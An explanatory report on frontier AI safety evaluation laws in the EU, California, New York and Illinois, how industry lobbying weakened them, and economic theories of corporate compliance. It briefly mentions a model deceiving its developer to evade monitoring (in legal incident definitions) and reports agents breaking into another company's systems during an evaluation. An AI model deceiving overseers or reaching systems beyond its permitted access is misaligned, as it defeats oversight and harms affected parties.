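# How AI developers comply with safety evaluation requirements they opposed

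## What AI developers must do, and under which laws

Safety evaluation requirements oblige companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models to test them for serious dangers, publish how they test and report what goes wrong. These companies, which lawmakers call frontier developers, include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The European Union's requirements began on 2 August 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. New York's begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois phases in its own over 2027 and 2028. Developers opposed several of these rules in draft and must now decide how to comply with them.

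The EU's Code of Practice sets out in detail how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The industry objected that the Code's requirement to bring in third-party evaluators went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these rules by the think tank CSIS, records that the final Code kept the requirement. But the Code excuses a developer whose model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or who cannot find adequate experts. Once the duties are in force, a company that fought the requirement could publish a report on tests its own staff ran, state that it found no qualified outsider, and claim compliance. A critic could call this evasion without either side having misread the Code.

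### Tests, documents and the force behind them

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities, whether it behaves dangerously, and whether its safeguards work. For example, to find out whether a model could help someone produce a pathogen, testers might switch off its safeguards, give it a set of laboratory-planning problems, and compare its score with a threshold the developer set beforehand. They would then switch the safeguards back on and try to trick the model into answering anyway (adversarial testing).

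Developers describe this work in two kinds of document. A safety framework applies across a developer's frontier models and states which risks the developer tests for, which results trigger safeguards, and what those safeguards are. A system card, published with a particular model, reports that model's test results and safeguards.

A mandate is a requirement backed by law or a contract, so someone outside the company can penalize it for not complying. A voluntary commitment has no such backing. For example, twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and a signatory that falls short risks its reputation but not a fine. A procurement condition is a contractual mandate that a supplier must meet to win the work, keep it or be paid. It binds only companies that want the sale, while a statute binds every company that crosses its threshold, willing or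 not.

A voluntary safety commitment can become a legal requirement. In the findings that open its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks as a voluntary best practice, but found that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes the framework compulsory and sets a penalty for breaking it. If a developer's contract with a federal body strictly conflicts with the statute, the contract prevails.

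### The mandates in December 2026

Four statutes and one code cover safety evaluations by AI developers. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act contains the European duties for the most capable models. California has SB 53, New York has the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois has SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Mandate | Main duties | Threshold | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
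|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed measures for meeting Article 55, including third-party evaluation with exceptions | Developers that choose to sign | Serves the Article 55 duties, in force since August 2025 | European Commission, through the Act | None of its own |
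| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | More than 10²⁶ training operations; for the framework, also revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also file a disclosure statement with the state | As in California | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; a state office for the filings | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
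| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York; also an independent audit every year | As in California | Disclosure statement 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency agency for the filings | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough measure of how capable it is. The state laws also count the computing used for later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Even so, the European rules cover many more models. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, that as of May 2026 three models were above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS inferred that the American criteria would cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is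 probably too few, because The Paypers, a trade publication that covered the opening of New York's registration portal in November 2026, lists Anthropic as well as OpenAI among the companies that must register.

The laws also differ in which dangers developers must test for. All three states define catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few things in that incident, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. In the EU, systemic risk also includes harm to public health and fundamental rights, and the Code adds large-scale manipulation. A set of tests that covers every risk in California's law could therefore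 be incomplete under the EU's rules.

Deadlines for reporting incidents differ by jurisdiction. California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. Under the EU Code, the deadline depends on the type of harm, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to a person's health or property. The state definitions of an incident also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is injured, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

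The EU's duties for AI developers existed for a year before the Commission could punish violations. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines. It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information. In the American states, the attorney general must bring a civil action to seek penalties, and private citizens cannot sue for them. The state penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report with each new model and report critical incidents, but the penalty clauses do not mention them.

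For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, California's $1 million cap is about 0.2% of that revenue, compared with 3% under the European rule, and the gap widens as the company grows. It is unclear how much a developer could owe California in total, because SB 53 caps the penalty "per violation" without defining what counts as one violation. A developer that ignored its framework for six months might have committed one violation or many.

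New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed the amendments she had negotiated (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A new state body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, will administer the law. A large developer that operates in the state without a current disclosure statement faces a further penalty of $1,000 a day, and Illinois has the same daily penalty.

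Illinois was the third state to adopt this template, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the mandatory audit the state's most notable addition. The Act delays both the framework and audit requirements until 1 January 2028, although The Paypers reports that the whole law takes effect at the start of 2027. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and how good its internal controls are. The Act does not require the auditor to test any models, so the audit differs from a third-party evaluation, which examines the model itself.

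No US federal law requires developers to evaluate their models. An executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, does so under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is also voluntary. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who surveyed the rules in November 2026, found several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require audits, incident reports and pre-release evaluations, but none had become law.

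### A duty to test, and a duty to follow one's own framework

The European and Californian rules work quite differently for a reluctant developer, although they look similar in outline and CSIS treats them as part of an emerging consensus.

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. A developer that runs no tests, or runs tests the field abandoned long ago, is in breach regardless of what it promised in its own policies.

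SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models inside the company before release. The developer decides where to set the thresholds and which tests to run. With each new model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it made under the framework and their results, which it can do in a system card. The attorney general can act if the developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework.

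Suppose two developers each release a model after three days of in-house tests. One developer's framework commits it to four weeks of outside testing for biological risks before every release, while the other's commits it to whatever evaluations it considers appropriate. In California, the first has broken the law and the second very likely has not, even though both did the same amount of testing. In the EU, both would be judged on whether three days of in-house tests met the state of the art. California's rule therefore gives a developer that dislikes it a reason to keep its commitments modest and vague.

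Publication limits how vague a developer can make its framework, because customers, journalists and rival companies can read it. A misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk is also a violation in itself, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. New York's wording is slightly stricter than that of California and Illinois. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while the other two states require only a description of how the developer approaches it. A developer may, however, rewrite its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 does not forbid a weaker version, as long as it still covers the ten topics.

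*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives a serious rationale for the design of California's SB 53. AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good tests into a statute, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and has public bodies check their claims. This approach works best when a developer wants to test well and only needs to show its work, and how well it works with other developers depends on how much public bodies actually check.

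The European duty is also inexact. CSIS describes the four obligations in Article 55 as broadly worded, with no specific compliance measures, and a developer may do the evaluation itself. The Code supplies the detail, but signing it is optional. A developer that neither signs the Code nor follows a recognised European standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". But under the EU law, the regulator makes the final decision on whether the testing was good enough.

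### Four ways to respond

A developer subject to one of these duties can respond in four ways. The example for each is an invented company that lobbied against the law and must publish summaries of its risk assessments no later than the day it deploys a new model. All three state laws contain this duty.

Substantive compliance means changing practice to serve the requirement's purpose. For example, a company might build a proper set of biological and cyber tests because it will now have to describe them publicly. If a safeguard fails, the company delays the release by two weeks to repair it, then reports both the failure and the repair in the summary it publishes on launch day.

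Minimal compliance means doing the least that a company can defend as meeting the wording of the law. The company runs the same short in-house test it has always run. In its system card, it writes one sentence under each heading the statute lists, stating that it assessed the model under its framework, that the model reached no threshold, and that no third party took part. These statements are true, but a reader learns almost nothing from them about how dangerous the model is. Whether this approach is lawful depends on exactly what the company committed to in its framework.

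Late compliance means meeting the requirement after its deadline. If the company launches the model in March and publishes the summaries in May, the public uses the model for two months without them. This is still late compliance, even though the summaries may be better than those of a competitor that published on time.

The remaining possibility is that the company launches the model and publishes nothing. It may be ignoring the law, or it may have a legal argument, for instance that the model is only a light revision of an older one and so neither "new" nor "substantially modified" under the statute. If a court accepted that argument, the company would have had no duty to publish. A regulator could not tell from the company's website which explanation applied.

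## How opposition changes a requirement before it applies

A company that objects to a safety requirement can try to change it before it takes effect, which usually does the company less harm than breaking it afterwards. Legislators in California and New York wrote mandatory outside audits into their bills and removed them after industry opposition. In Europe, Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice. Other opponents have asked for delays, gone to court, or pressed Congress for a national law that would override state laws. Developers have to comply only with the requirements that remain, so a good compliance record may partly reflect how much lawmakers had already weakened the requirements.

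### California's veto and its second bill

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, would have regulated what developers did as well as what they published. Before training a frontier model, a developer would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required an outside auditor, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules. A developer whose model caused harm could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the maximum first penalty would have been at least $10 million.

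OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should write such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced his veto message in its September analysis of the successor bill, SB 53. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He then appointed a group of experts to supply the evidence he thought the bill lacked.

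SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, still covers only large models, and its main duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. Newsom's objection about size therefore applies to the law he signed at least as much as to the bill he vetoed. The duties changed more, with SB 53 dropping the shutdown requirement, the ban on risky releases and the state board. These lighter duties probably explain its success better than any change in scope, although the experts' report also gave it a firmer basis.

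The audit requirement returned for a few weeks in 2025. The experts had called third-party risk assessment essential, and in July Wiener agreed to require an annual independent audit of whether each large developer followed its own safety protocol. The audits would have begun in 2030. Commenters had warned that AI evaluation lacked standards, that evaluators struggled to get access to models, and that there might be too few qualified auditors, according to a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee thought that a four-year delay would give an auditing market time to develop, and that requiring audits could help create that market.

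Legislators had removed the audits by 5 September. The committee's September analysis lists this among thirteen ways they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Several of these match requests that the California Chamber of Commerce and allied technology trade groups had made in July. For example, the groups objected to publishing safety protocols "in specific detail", which they compared to a bank putting the location of its security cameras online. The final text requires developers to describe only how they approach each topic. The groups also objected to letting the attorney general redefine which developers the law covers, and the final text instead lets the Department of Technology recommend changes for the legislature to make. They wanted the ban on misleading statements to apply only to intentional ones, and got an exemption for reasonable statements made in good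 faith.

Other changes lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and reduced what outsiders could see. Instead of publishing its assessments of the risks from using its models internally on its website, a developer would send confidential summaries of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so an outside specialist hired to attack a developer's model has less protection than an employee doing the same work.

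SB 53 omits two of the changes the trade groups requested: 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for incident reports. Anthropic supported the bill, but in September the Chamber of Progress, another technology trade association, still opposed it, and the Chamber of Commerce's coalition wanted further amendments.

### New York's changes after the vote

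Opponents of New York's RAISE Act won concessions after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The bill required independent audits, protected whistleblowers, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments with legislators as part of the agreement to sign it. The amended law has no audit requirement or whistleblower protections, and its maximum penalties are a tenth as large. CSIS attributes the loss of the audits to fierce opposition.

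The amendments also changed which models the law covers. The original bill applied to some distilled models (small models trained on the outputs of larger ones) if they cost at least $5 million to train, probably because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable one. The final law dropped this category and adopted California's thresholds. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is stricter than California's.

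CSIS similarly found that, among the American bills it compared, the most demanding failed and those that mirrored what the industry already did became law. Illinois is a partial exception because its audit requirement survived. Its audits will begin in 2028, two years earlier than California's legislators had considered realistic for audits in their state.

### Refusal, delay and litigation

Developers that opposed the EU's Code of Practice could decline all or part of it, because signing is voluntary. Meta declined in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code.

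xAI accepted the Code's measures on testing, which are in the safety chapter, and objected to the rest of the Code. Meta avoided the Code's requirement for third-party evaluators, but Article 55 still applies to any model it makes above the threshold, and Meta must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

So far, the EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not its duties for frontier models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate has until 2 August 2028. European companies had asked for a pause, and the Commission accepted that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready.

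Lawsuits have also targeted related laws rather than the frontier statutes. xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that this would reveal its trade secrets. It also sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as did the federal Justice Department. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a milder law based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". It is hard to know how much the suits contributed to the change, since Colorado had already postponed the original Act once.

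### Replacing state laws with a federal one

A single federal law could pre-empt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, leaving them without effect. An early attempt failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a 2025 budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration then tried to do something similar without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's original Act. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has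 the power to do this. By the end of November none of these steps had produced a statute or a court ruling against a state AI law.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their June draft. The version they introduced in July would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who withdrew his own AI safety bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

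On 19 November Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The politics had moved in that direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. State governors of both parties also asked Congress to leave room for state rules, although PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* notes that they would let the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope. Those risks arguably include catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the governors' position may protect SB 53 less than it seems to.

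### How good the objections were

Some of the objections identify real problems. The Chamber of Progress argued in July 2025 that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk was so vague that officials or whistleblowers could accuse a responsible developer over what its model might enable rather than anything it had done. The final definition is narrower and excludes, for example, information that is already public in a similar form. But it still depends on whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", which two competent experts could judge differently for the same model.

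The argument about secrecy seems stronger for security measures than for test results. A detailed account of how a developer protects its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could help a thief. SB 53 lets developers redact such details if they explain why, and the Chamber of Progress replied that even the explanation could expose a weakness. As for test results, Google and OpenAI had both published statements about how close their models were to the companies' own danger thresholds before any law required it.

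Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, complains mainly about conflicting state rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of online safety laws that require age verification while restricting the personal data a company needs to verify anyone's age. A company may be unable to meet both requirements. The differences between the three frontier laws add paperwork, but the laws don't conflict in this way. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too.

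The industry's best-known cost estimate is of little use for judging the cost of frontier laws. CCIA's chief economist calculated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, whereas SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, many of which already wrote most of the documents the law requires.

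### What compliance with a modest rule can prove

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They called the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it the depth of cooperation. The deeper a treaty is, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to prevent it. Other scholars had concluded that enforcement matters little because states obey most of the treaties they sign, even when nobody punishes violations, but this high compliance might mean only that the treaties were shallow. The same problem applies to any law that its targets helped to shape.

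Suppose ten developers each test their models for three days before release. If a law requires three days, all ten comply but do no additional testing. If it requires ten days, and six developers comply while four still test for three, compliance is only 60% but the industry does 42 more days of testing in total. Someone who looked only at compliance rates would prefer the first law.

Companies can't opt out of a statute the way states can decline to sign a treaty. But they can lobby to bring its requirements closer to what they already do, which creates the same problem. Anthropic said in its letter supporting SB 53 that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A supporter has a reason to make a bill sound easy to comply with, so this claim needs to be checked for each requirement.

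| Duty under SB 53 | Practice before the law | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted frameworks or similar approaches | A legal duty to follow the framework, review it yearly and justify material changes |
| Report with each new model | Developers published system cards that varied widely in detail | A deadline, and required summaries of risk assessments and their results |
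| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Google and OpenAI reported on their own thresholds | A duty to describe thresholds, but no rule on where to set them |
| Outside evaluation | Voluntary | A duty to disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Risks from internal use | No dedicated channel to the state | Regular confidential summaries to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | No dedicated channel to the state | A report within 15 days |
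| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who reported violations of law | Protection for safety staff who report catastrophic dangers even if no law was broken, and an anonymous internal channel |

The comparison mostly supports Anthropic's claim on testing. SB 53 doesn't require any developer to run a test that it wasn't already running. If a company already had a framework and published system cards, its full compliance with the first two duties would be weak evidence that the law changed its behaviour, though the law did make its promises enforceable. The duties toward the state and employees demand more, because they require companies to hand over information they could previously keep private. A developer's record on incident reports should therefore be better evidence of its willingness to comply than a framework on its website.

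Complying with the law also takes more work for some companies than for others. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The Midas Project, which tracks whether companies keep their voluntary Seoul commitments, graded Anthropic B– and the other leading developers C or worse. A developer near the bottom of these rankings could have a lot of new work to do to write a framework that covers all ten topics, though it could still meet the requirement by accurately describing a limited testing programme.

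However, a rule's depth depends on what a company would have done without it, which may differ from what the company did before the rule existed. Anthropic warned in its letter that without SB 53, competition could push the developers of increasingly powerful models to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. If so, a law that only preserved current practice would still make a difference, and a comparison with earlier practice would miss it. SB 53 mainly protects disclosure in this way, since a developer under competitive pressure can still weaken its framework openly.

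### The companies' proposals in 2026

Several developers began asking for binding rules in 2026, although the industry remained divided over even voluntary ones. In May the White House planned an executive order under which companies could give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before release. President Trump cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony on 21 May, saying he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China (Los Angeles Times, *Trump calls off AI executive order*, 2026).

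Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which draws on the *Washington Post*, attributes the decision to calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. They argued that companies would be afraid to release a model without government clearance, so the voluntary system would become compulsory in practice. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk and Meta both denied influencing the decision and said the conversations with Trump took place only afterwards. OpenAI's chief lobbyist broadly supported the order, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

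Trump had signed a new version of the abandoned order by 2 June. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as asking companies for up to 30 days. That was two-thirds less than the draft had asked for, even though compliance was voluntary. Press reports also credit Zuckerberg with drafting the voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign.

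*Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a newsletter essay critical of the industry, reports that in May OpenAI endorsed third-party audits in a state bill for the first time, and that Anthropic backed the same Illinois bill. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic has since shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows that Anthropic's draft bill is stricter than SB 53 in important respects. The bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, and evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models. The department could also ask a federal judge to stop a model's release or use, but only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control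 posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

One explanation for these proposals is that companies had seen the dangers firsthand. In April Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. OpenAI called for national rules about two months later. This explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which had already written in its 2025 letter on SB 53 that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level".

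The less generous explanation is that the companies expected regulation anyway and preferred one mild national law to a growing number of stricter state ones. Three states had adopted frontier laws by September, and Illinois had shown that an audit requirement could survive. The override clause in Anthropic's draft supports this reading, but the mandatory testing and evaluators don't. A company that only wanted a mild rule could have proposed a federal copy of SB 53. A developer might also sincerely want strong rules and still prefer a single regulator.

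The two motives would lead to different positions on Trahan's federal floor. A company that mainly wants safer practice across the industry could accept it, because it would bind every large developer and leave stricter state laws in place. A company that mainly wants to escape those state laws would gain little from it. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so developers had not yet had to take a position.

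## What makes a reluctant firm comply

The simplest theory of compliance is that a company obeys a rule when breaking it would cost more. Researchers who interviewed managers and inspectors in other industries found that cost matters, but so do other influences, including whether managers think the rule is fair, who is watching them, and how the regulator treats them. These influences could matter a great deal under the American frontier AI laws, because the fines are small compared with a large developer's revenue.

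### The deterrence model

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and resources in other ways. He meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as theft. In his model offenders don't need unusual motives, only different costs and benefits from other people. For a company facing a costly rule, this gives a simple condition. The company complies when

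C < p × (F + L)

C is the extra cost of complying compared with what the company would have done without the rule. p is the probability that a regulator or court sanctions the company for a violation, and F is the fine. L is every other loss that follows from the sanction, such as legal fees, departing customers or a ban on sales.

The condition follows from Becker's formula for an offence's value to the offender, p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Here Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is how much the offender values a given sum. If a company values every dollar equally, the formula reduces to Y − pf, the gain minus the average punishment. For a company that skips a required test, Y is the cost it saves (C) and f is the fine plus the other losses (F + L).

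If a company is indifferent to risk, doubling the probability of punishment deters it exactly as much as doubling the punishment. A company that dislikes risk would worry more about a rare large fine than about frequent small ones that cost the same on average. Becker noted, however, that people with judicial experience commonly believed the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. He added that no prominent theory explained why.

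A violation is less likely to be penalised than detected. If a regulator notices one violation in five, can prove half of those, and penalises half of the ones it can prove, the probability of a sanction is 5%.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has a turnover of $20 billion a year, or about $385 million a week. Proper testing would delay its next model by one week, and it would lose 5% of that week's revenue because some customers would go to a competitor. The extra cost of complying is therefore about $19 million, before counting the other losses (L).

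Complying would cost the company $19.2 million. California can impose a penalty of at most $1 million for one violation, so the company would save about $18 million by skipping the tests even if that penalty were certain. The maximum European fine would be 3% of turnover, or $600 million, so the company should comply if it thinks its chance of receiving that fine is higher than 3.2% ($19.2 million divided by $600 million).

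The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Extra cost of complying | Probability needed with a $1 million penalty | Probability needed with a $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week's delay, 5% of revenue lost | $19.2 million | Impossible | 3.2% |
| One week's delay, 1% of revenue lost | $3.8 million | Impossible | 0.6% |
| Four weeks' delay, 10% of revenue lost | $154 million | Impossible | 26% |
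| No delay, $500,000 of extra staff time | $0.5 million | 50% | 0.08% |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the company expected a fine of $60 million, a tenth of the European maximum, the probability of punishment needed to deter it would rise from 3.2% in the original example to 32%. California's total fine could exceed $1 million if a court counted several violations. But even $20 million for twenty violations would deter this company only if it thought punishment was at least 96% likely.

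Other losses can matter more than the fine. If news of a California penalty cost the company 1% of its annual revenue, or $200 million, a chance of just under 10% of being sanctioned would be enough to deter it. Almost all of the deterrence would come from customers' reactions rather than the fine. If the company earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe and the Commission shut it out of that market for three months, it would lose $1.25 billion, about twice the maximum fine.

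If companies behaved as the model assumes, the state penalties alone would be enough to make a developer publish a document or file a report, which costs little. They would not be enough to make it delay an important release, even if its framework had promised the tests and skipping them was plainly illegal. A delay would depend on the other losses or on motives besides money. Becker's full model can account for such motives through a catch-all term that includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, but the simple condition leaves them out.

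### Motives other than the fine

Economists have known since the 1980s that firms comply with regulations more often than the expected penalties would explain, a pattern they call the Harrington paradox.

The political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz tried to explain why firms break rules, using interviews from the late 1970s with American enforcement officials and managers at companies such as steel foundries, oil refineries and nursing homes. They described three kinds of violator. Calculating firms break a rule because doing so is profitable. Principled objectors break it because their managers consider it unreasonable. Incompetent firms mean to comply but fail, perhaps because nobody understood the rule or supervised the staff. Kagan and Scholz proposed deterrence for calculators, negotiation for objectors, and education for the incompetent.

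Kagan and Scholz argued that enforcement designed for one kind of violator is counterproductive against other kinds. An AI developer might fail to report a safety incident within 72 hours because it hid the incident to protect a product launch, because its managers thought the incident trivial and the legal definition absurd, or because its engineers recorded the incident without telling the lawyers. A large fine makes sense against the company that hid the incident, but it wouldn't fix a broken reporting line by itself, and it might lead managers who object to the definition to fight the regulator over every later report.

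A regulator may not be able to tell these companies apart, because a calculating company has good reason to claim that it was confused or had doubts about the rule. Its managers may even believe this, since people who break a rule for money can convince themselves afterwards that the rule was unreasonable. The interviews also can't show how common each kind of violator is, because Kagan and Scholz did not choose the companies systematically.

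Their interviews suggest another way a law can work without anyone fearing a fine. Several corporate safety managers said that supervisors cooperated more readily when the managers could tell them that the law required a measure. A legal duty could similarly help an AI developer's evaluation team argue for another week of testing when a product team wants to launch.

Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, tested several motives together for Danish farmers' compliance with environmental rules. Normative motives (a sense of duty) and social motives (a wish for other people's approval) influenced compliance as much as calculated motives, such as avoiding a fine. Farmers' knowledge of the rules was also critical. Formality by inspectors helped up to a point, but coercion could backfire. May and Winter (1999), in *Håndhævelse og efterlevelse af regulering*,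 an earlier study of how Danish municipalities enforced these rules, found that agencies' enforcement choices mattered more than individual inspectors' style.

Large frontier developers are much less likely than farmers to be unaware of the rules, because they employ lawyers and often helped negotiate those rules. They may still lack the ability to comply well, particularly if they have never run serious biological tests.

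A sense of duty also depends on whether people accept the authority behind a rule. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported interviewing 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and interviewing 804 of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate said they obeyed the law more, even after Tyler accounted for fear of punishment. They judged legitimacy largely by whether the authorities treated people fairly.

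If this carries over to companies, a developer that thinks legislators gave it a fair hearing may be more willing to comply, so the concessions that weakened the law may also have improved compliance with it. But Tyler relied on people's own accounts of minor offences, and a company's lawyers, researchers and chief executive may disagree about whether a law deserves to be obeyed.

### The social licence to operate

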